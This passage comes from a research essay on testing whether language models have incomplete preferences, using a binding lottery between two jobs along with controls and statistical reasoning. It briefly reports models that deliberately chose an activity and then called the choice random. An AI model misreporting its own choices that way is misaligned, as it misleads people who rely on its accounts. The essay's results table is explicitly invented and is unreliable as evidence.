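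Giving models an explicit way to avoid choosing can help, but they may overuse it. In another task, models read 150 comparisons among 100 items and had to say whether one item ranked above another. If A beats B and B beats C, A ranks above C. When no such chain linked the two items, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recognized this when answering in its own words, but always did when given a multiple-choice list that included "not enough information to decide". It also overused that option on pairs that a chain did link, where its accuracy fell from 100 to 33 percent. Models offered a coin flip could likewise choose it even when they are able to rank the options.

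These results do not directly show gaps in the models' own preferences, because the person in the example may firmly prefer one pair of dishes even though the prompt does not include that preference. But a model that overlooks this missing information when it has the whole ranking may also overlook a gap in its own preferences and name a job anyway. An assistant's failure to ask for a coin is therefore only weak evidence that it can rank the letters and the rosters.

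### Taking the request at face value

The best reason to take a model's request for a random draw literally is that a model's decision not to choose seems informative. *Mind the Gap* asked models which of 16 values mattered more, and compared that ranking with the one implied by their forced choices in 3,000 dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the two rankings had a correlation of about 0.2 when the model had to name a value each time. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" and the researchers excluded those answers. The model apparently gave neutral answers to comparisons where a forced answer would have been a poor guide to its choices in the dilemmas.

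Opting out can also depend on the details of a case. With reasoning off, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the random draw in every kidney and lung cancer trial that Hosseini and colleagues ran with patients who smoked. In the hip replacement trials, where smoking would complicate recovery from surgery, it chose the non-smoker 85 percent of the time. If the request for a draw were a stock phrase, it would probably not vary this much between cases. Models also tend to commit to an answer even when the information doesn't determine one, so an unprompted request for a coin goes against their usual behaviour. Economists already accept similar reports from people, as Nielsen and Rigotti did when their subjects answered "I don't know".

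Those subjects, however, said they did not know how they ranked two gambles. Saying "a coin should decide" proposes a way to make the choice, and someone who prefers the letters can say it too. Taken at their word, the models in the kidney study were expressing a belief in equal treatment rather than incomparability. The neutral answers in *Mind the Gap* are ambiguous too, because ties, missing details and evasions would also make forced answers a poor guide. A model's own explanation may not resolve the ambiguity, since some of the models that planned the friends' weekend deliberately chose an activity and then called the pick random.

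Choices that the assistant has to carry out provide a partial check on what its request for a coin means. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models pick tasks and then perform them, and found stable tendencies, such as choosing shorter tasks when the work was tedious. If the assistant asks for a coin but nearly always chooses the letters when it must pick a task and do it, whatever the order and labels, it may have preferred them all along, or it may be following a completion rule.

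The same method can find pairs of jobs in which one is plainly better and the assistant reliably picks it. If the assistant asks for a coin flip about as often for those pairs as for the letters and the rosters, its request isn't evidence that the letters and the rosters are incomparable.

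## Designing a lottery test for a language model

A researcher can avoid many of these problems by making the random draw themselves. The model chooses the letters job, the rosters job or an even lottery between them, and the researcher runs the lottery if the model chooses it. The researcher then uses the model's choice among these three options as evidence, rather than the job it ends up doing.

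A search found no published experiment that ran a binding lottery of this kind on language models, though one may exist. Several experiments include parts of it. Dickerson and colleagues offered models a coin flip between kidney patients, but the cases were hypothetical and nobody flipped a coin. Yang gave models a real draw, but they saw the result before they chose and could ignore it. Wang and colleagues had models perform the tasks they picked, but offered no lottery.

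### The steps

Each call is a new conversation with five steps:

1. Before the call, a program draws a number between 0 and 1 and stores it where the model cannot see it. The decision rule is the same for every call: a number below 0.5 means the letters, and any other number means the rosters.
2. The researcher describes both jobs to the model and offers three answers: do the letters, do the rosters, or let the program assign one of them with equal chances. The prompt states that the assignment is final.
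3. The model replies with the label of one answer, and the program records it.
4. If the model chose a job, the program assigns that job. If it chose the lottery, the program looks up the stored number and applies the rule.
5. The program sends the materials for the assigned job only, and the model does the work.

When the lottery is one of the listed answers, the model can choose it, and the researcher does not have to interpret or discard an unexpected reply. Because the program makes the draw, the model's tendency to pick one side of a coin 85 percent of the time cannot be mistaken for a preference for translation. The researcher stores the number and fixes the rule beforehand so that the model cannot choose a rule after the draw, as Betley and colleagues saw models do. The rule refers to jobs rather than labels, so it stays the same when the researcher changes the order of the answers.

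With the last step, the model never receives the letters, so it can't draw the rosters and then translate the letters. It can still refuse the job or do it badly, and the researcher should record such cases separately.

A similar design exists for people. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let subjects choose one or more items from menus of gift cards. One menu counted at the end. A subject who had chosen everything on it received a random item, after agreeing with the experimenter which numbers stood for which cards. Subjects chose both items on 16 percent of the two-item menus. Gerasimou interprets this as indifference, which follows if subjects can rank all the items. But subjects who could not rank the cards might also have chosen both, and the experiment did not sweeten either card to distinguish the two cases.

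The protocol leaves two problems unsolved. First, a model that reasons before answering may flip an imaginary coin in its reasoning and then name a job, which the program will record as a direct choice. The researcher can look for such flips in the reasoning, but many companies provide only summaries of it. Second, the model's request for the lottery also comes from a random draw over tokens, so a model that asks for the lottery in 60 percent of calls doesn't necessarily want it 60 percent of the time.

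### The controls

Three answers can appear in six orders, and three labels can be assigned to them in six ways, which makes 36 versions of the prompt. Both order and labels can affect which answer a model chooses. Foster found that when Nemotron answered without reasoning, it chose an action 48 percentage points more often under the label Z than under W. Wang and colleagues tested which questions models prefer to answer and found strong position biases in six of the 20 models. Given two equally attractive questions, each of those six would have chosen the one in its favored position at least about 76 percent of the time.

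In the next control, the researcher offers two identical copies of the letters. Buchanan and Foster point out that with only two answers, an indifferent model without a position bias should give each label half the probability. But an exact tie does not determine how often a model should ask for a lottery, so the researcher uses the model's own rate of lottery requests for this tied pair as the baseline.

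The researcher also needs a pair in which one job is better in every respect, so that even someone with incomplete preferences can rank them. The options could be translating letters from clean transcripts and translating the same letters from blurred scans with lines missing. Some models might prefer the puzzle of the scans, so the researcher should first check that the model reliably picks the transcripts when it must choose. The model may still choose the lottery when it is offered. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) reports that people often choose a coin flip in moral dilemmas even when the options are not equal in value.

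The researcher then sweetens each job separately. In one condition the letters come with the glossary, and in another the rosters come with a note of the date when the fault first appeared. This can expose a hidden preference. Suppose the model slightly prefers the rosters but often asks for a lottery when two options are close. Lottery requests may rise with the glossary, which narrows the gap, and should fall with the note, which widens it. If the jobs are incomparable, neither improvement has to change how often the model asks for a lottery.

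To check that the model sees each change as an improvement, the researcher should again compare the job with and without the change. Comparing each version with the other job is a less reliable check. Ajayi and colleagues found that models correctly ranked better and worse versions of the same item 97.3 percent of the time. But when the models compared those versions with a fixed alternative, the better versions did at least as well as the worse ones throughout the series only 59.5 percent of the time.

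Next, the researcher adds a small drawback to the lottery. Experiments on people use money, but a model has no obvious use for it. A tedious chore may work better, such as converting ten numbers to Roman numerals before the program announces the result. Most of the models that Wang and colleagues tested tended to pick a short version of such a chore over a long one. The researcher should check that this model prefers the letters alone to the letters with ten numerals, since otherwise the chore is not a drawback.

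The last control changes the wording of the lottery. The standard wording could be "let the program assign one at random", and the alternative "flip a coin". If the model's requests for a lottery depend heavily on the word "coin", it may be repeating a stock phrase. Another version could replace the lottery with the neutral answers from *Mind the Gap*, "Equal" and "Depends". These give more information about why the model doesn't choose, but they don't select an option for the researcher to carry out.

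### What each explanation predicts

The table applies when the improvements and the cost are small but noticeable and the researcher has ruled out order and label effects. "Any" means the explanation is consistent with all three answers.

| Explanation | Original pair | Identical copies | One job plainly better | Either job sweetened | Small cost on lottery | "Coin" in the wording | Cannot be separated from |
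|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict preference | Preferred job | Any | Better job | A job | Preferred job | No effect | Incomparability without a cautious rule |
| Indifference | Any | Any | Better job | Sweetened job | Either job | May have an effect | Incomparability without a cautious rule |
| Incomparability, cautious completion rule | Lottery | Any | Better job | Lottery | Lottery | No effect | Taste for mixing; incomparability without a cautious rule |
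| Incomparability, no cautious rule | Any | Any | Better job | Any | Any | May have an effect | Every other row except habit |
| Taste for mixing | Lottery | Any | Better job or lottery | Lottery | Lottery | No effect | Incomparability with or without a cautious rule; sometimes habit |
| Habit of asking for coins | Lottery | Lottery | Lottery | Lottery | Lottery | May have an effect | Sometimes a taste for mixing |

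The protocol cannot separate a cautious completion rule from a taste for mixing, even if it adds a penalty to the lottery. In the earlier two-criterion example, a chore that took one point from each of the lottery's scores would leave both at 5, still above each job's worst score of 2. A cautious chooser would therefore still take the lottery, whether or not it had a complete ranking.

Incomparability is even harder to identify in a model that does not follow a cautious rule. The model might always choose the letters because it settles hard cases by picking the more literary job, and this would look like a strict preference. The protocol can therefore provide evidence of incomparability but cannot show that a model's preferences are complete.

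A model that likes mixing may choose a lottery even when one option is plainly worse, as many of the people studied by Agranov, Healy and Nielsen did. Its choices would then look like a habit of asking for lotteries. A narrower habit is a greater problem for the test. If training has taught a model to suggest a coin flip only when a choice is difficult, the model will pass the controls with identical copies and with a plainly better job, and its answers will match those of a cautious chooser who finds the options incomparable.

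### Invented results for one pair

The following figures are invented to show how a researcher would read the results. Each condition has 200 calls, five or six for each version of the prompt.

| Condition (invented data) | First job | Second job | Lottery | Lottery share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters or rosters | 44 | 32 | 124 | 62% |
| Two identical copies of the letters | 86 | 82 | 32 | 16% |
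| Clean transcripts or damaged scans | 192 | 2 | 6 | 3% |
| Letters with glossary, or rosters | 56 | 28 | 116 | 58% |
| Letters, or rosters with note | 40 | 46 | 114 | 57% |
| Lottery costs ten Roman numerals | 54 | 40 | 106 | 53% |
| "Flip a coin" | 40 | 30 | 130 | 65% |

If the calls are independent draws from one fixed probability p, the 95 percent margin of error for n calls is about

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n).

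With 200 calls, the 95 percent margin of error is 6.9 percentage points for a share of 50 percent, 6.7 points for the 62 percent in the first row, and 2.4 points for the 3 percent in the third row.

An exact tie between the jobs cannot explain these results. If the model had valued them equally, its requests for the lottery should have nearly disappeared when either job improved, but they stayed at 58 and 57 percent. A general habit of asking for coins is also unlikely, because the model rarely asked when the jobs were identical or one was plainly better. The remaining explanations are that the model cannot compare the jobs, that it has a taste for mixing, or that it habitually asks for coins only when a choice is difficult.

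The small changes are less informative. The margin of error for a difference between two of these shares is about 10 points, so the fall from 62 to 58 percent could reflect no real change or a real fall of nearly 14 points. The glossary may have settled the choice in some calls, but the data show only that it did not remove most of the requests.

The researcher also has to explain why the model named a job in 38 percent of the original calls, because a cautious chooser would take the lottery every time. The model may have reasoned to different conclusions in different calls, or settled some choices by imagining a coin flip.

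Pooling the 36 versions could hide a simpler explanation. A model that takes the lottery unless it is listed last would choose it in about 67 percent of the calls, which is within the margin of error of 62 percent. Suppose the model chose the lottery in 43 of the 67 calls that listed it first, 41 of the 67 that listed it second and 40 of the 66 that listed it last. Those counts would rule out this position rule, which predicts 67, 67 and 0. The other controls could miss the rule if the model follows it only when the choice is hard.

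### Why 200 calls are not 200 subjects

If 62 percent of 200 people chose the lottery, we could estimate how common that choice is among people like them. Two hundred calls to one model test a single subject whose memory is erased after every answer, so the same result would not show that 62 percent of models would choose the lottery. A different model might never choose it. More calls only make the estimate for this model more precise. In Foster's experiment, for example, the margin of error was about 9 points with 120 calls and 4.5 points with 480.

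Testing one model can still be enough to answer the question, because a single incomparable pair makes that model's preferences incomplete. But a convincing result for the letters and the rosters would not show how many other pairs are incomparable.

The 200 calls may not be 200 separate observations of the question, either. When three models with public weights answered without reasoning, Foster found that the choice probabilities differed between versions of the prompt in 35 of 36 tests. In the extreme case, where a model always gives the same answer to the same version, the 200 calls would contain only 36 distinct observations. The researcher would know the share for those 36 prompts almost exactly. But if the prompts were a random sample of possible ways to ask the question, the margin of error for a share of 50 percent would be about 16 points. Even that is optimistic, because the 36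 prompts use nearly the same sentences.

Asking a different type of question could change the results further. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown and repetitive work, in five formats. These included a forced choice, a direct request for an exchange rate and a prediction of the model's own next choice. Of the total difference between models, 87.6 percent depended on the format, and the rest held across formats. Hung estimates that it would take about 38 formats to measure a model's ranking of the outcomes reliably.

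Those numbers may not apply to choices between jobs. Three of the eight models gave too few usable answers to be included in the main analysis, and some disagreement is natural when a model makes a choice in one format and gives an exchange rate in another. Still, the numbers are a good reason to repeat the lottery test in a format that differs from the first in more than wording.

### Letting the model set the odds

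Agranov and Ortoleva's dial is one such format. The model picks a number from 0 to 10 to set its chance of getting the letters, and the program draws at those odds.

With the dial, a language model can state a chance of 30 percent in a single answer, whereas the basic protocol offers only a certain choice or an even lottery. The model also doesn't have to produce that chance by varying its answers. This seems to suit language models' abilities, because the models that Jang and colleagues tested could describe distributions that they could not draw from.

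However, those models were describing distributions that the researchers had given them. To report its own wish about the odds, a model would need to have one and be able to put it into numbers. The researcher has no correct answer to check that report against, so accuracy in describing a given distribution does not establish accuracy in reporting a wish.

A favourite number could also be mistaken for a preference. Suppose the model tends to answer 7 whatever the options are. On the standard dial, this would look like a preference for a 70 percent chance of the letters. The researcher can test this by reversing the dial in half the calls, so that higher numbers favour the rosters. If the model prefers a 70 percent chance of the letters, it should now enter 3. If it enters 7 again, the number is a habit. Averaging the two versions would be a mistake, because chances of 70 and 30 percent average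 to 50, which looks like a preference for an even lottery.

The wording of the dial has to make clear that the number will be used as a probability. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) had models state their preference as a percentage, from 0 for a complete preference for one option to 100 for a complete preference for the other. A model that mildly prefers the letters might reasonably answer 60 to that question and still want a 100 percent chance of getting them. The wording also has to distinguish the number from a forecast, because a model might correctly predict that it will pick the first-listed job 95 percent of the time without wanting those odds.

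Researchers can partly check the dial's results by comparing them with ordinary choices. In Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, subjects who never mixed over a range gave similar answers on the dial and in the ordinary lists, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.91. Those who did mix usually switched in the ordinary list at a point inside the range where they had mixed. A researcher could offer a model seven versions of the letters, from much worse to much better, and see whether it also switches inside the range where it mixes. If the model enters intermediate numbers for the third to fifth versions but already chooses the letters reliably at the first, the dial and the choices are inconsistent.

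*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) compared models' stated preferences with how they moved through a virtual environment and which conversation topics they selected. In some models, stated preferences correlated reliably with behaviour. This gives some support for using stated preferences as evidence, but a model could correctly report which topic it prefers and still give meaningless odds.

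### What the model stands to gain or lose

Economists pay subjects according to their choices because people may answer carelessly or untruthfully when nothing depends on the answer. Real stakes can also change what people choose. Foster cites research in which people became more risk-averse when real payoffs grew, but not when hypothetical payoffs did. When Foster made the hypothetical prizes ten times larger in games with models, no model's average choice changed by more than 4.4 percentage points.

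Promising a model something it ranks highly may not give it a real stake. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first had seven models choose between outcomes, such as saving the lives of different groups of people. The choices were consistent enough to predict new ones with 94 percent accuracy. Zhou and Ackerman then told the models that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their work won a competition, and had them write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, no better than chance.

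The models could do better work, because the work they produced when directly told to try hard won 76.8 percent of the comparisons. They also responded to some outcomes, doing worse work when winning would fund something harmful. So the rankings described how the models chose but did not predict how hard they worked. The rankings may still be meaningful, because a preference might affect choices but not effort. But the results make it risky to assume that a promised reward or penalty matters to a model the way money matters to a person.

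Assigning the model real jobs avoids promises about distant outcomes. Wang and colleagues argue that their models' choices had consequences even if the models suspected a test, because the models had to do the work they picked. The models tended to choose shorter versions of tedious jobs, which shows that the work itself affected their choices, but not that writing a long list of Roman numerals is a burden for them. The researchers measured effort by output length, which they concede may not capture what effort is for a model.

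Carrying out the assignment also can't affect the earlier choice. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) had models choose one of two tasks and told them to do it, but the software stopped each reply before the work began. Wang and colleagues let models finish the shorter tasks but cut off the occupational ones after 300 tokens to save money. The models couldn't know this when they chose. With the same prompt and settings, a model gives each answer the same probability whether or not the software will later let it finish the task. If the calls are independent, the model also can't learn from experience that the researcher keeps promises.

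The choice therefore depends on whether the model treats the assignment as real. A researcher can test this by running the original pair in two versions, one stating that the assigned job will follow and the other that the choice is hypothetical. If the model chooses the lottery equally often in both, the prospect of doing the work has little effect on its choices. This could mean that the model has nothing at stake, or that it treated both versions as hypothetical.

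The researcher should still carry out the assignments. Otherwise the prompt would be false, and the researcher could not test whether the model does a job as well when the lottery assigns it as when the model chooses it. The researcher could also let the model finish one job and then offer the same three answers again in the same conversation. The model would then make its second choice after doing the work and seeing the researcher honour an assignment. However, it could also see its first answer, and might ask for a different job only to balance the two.
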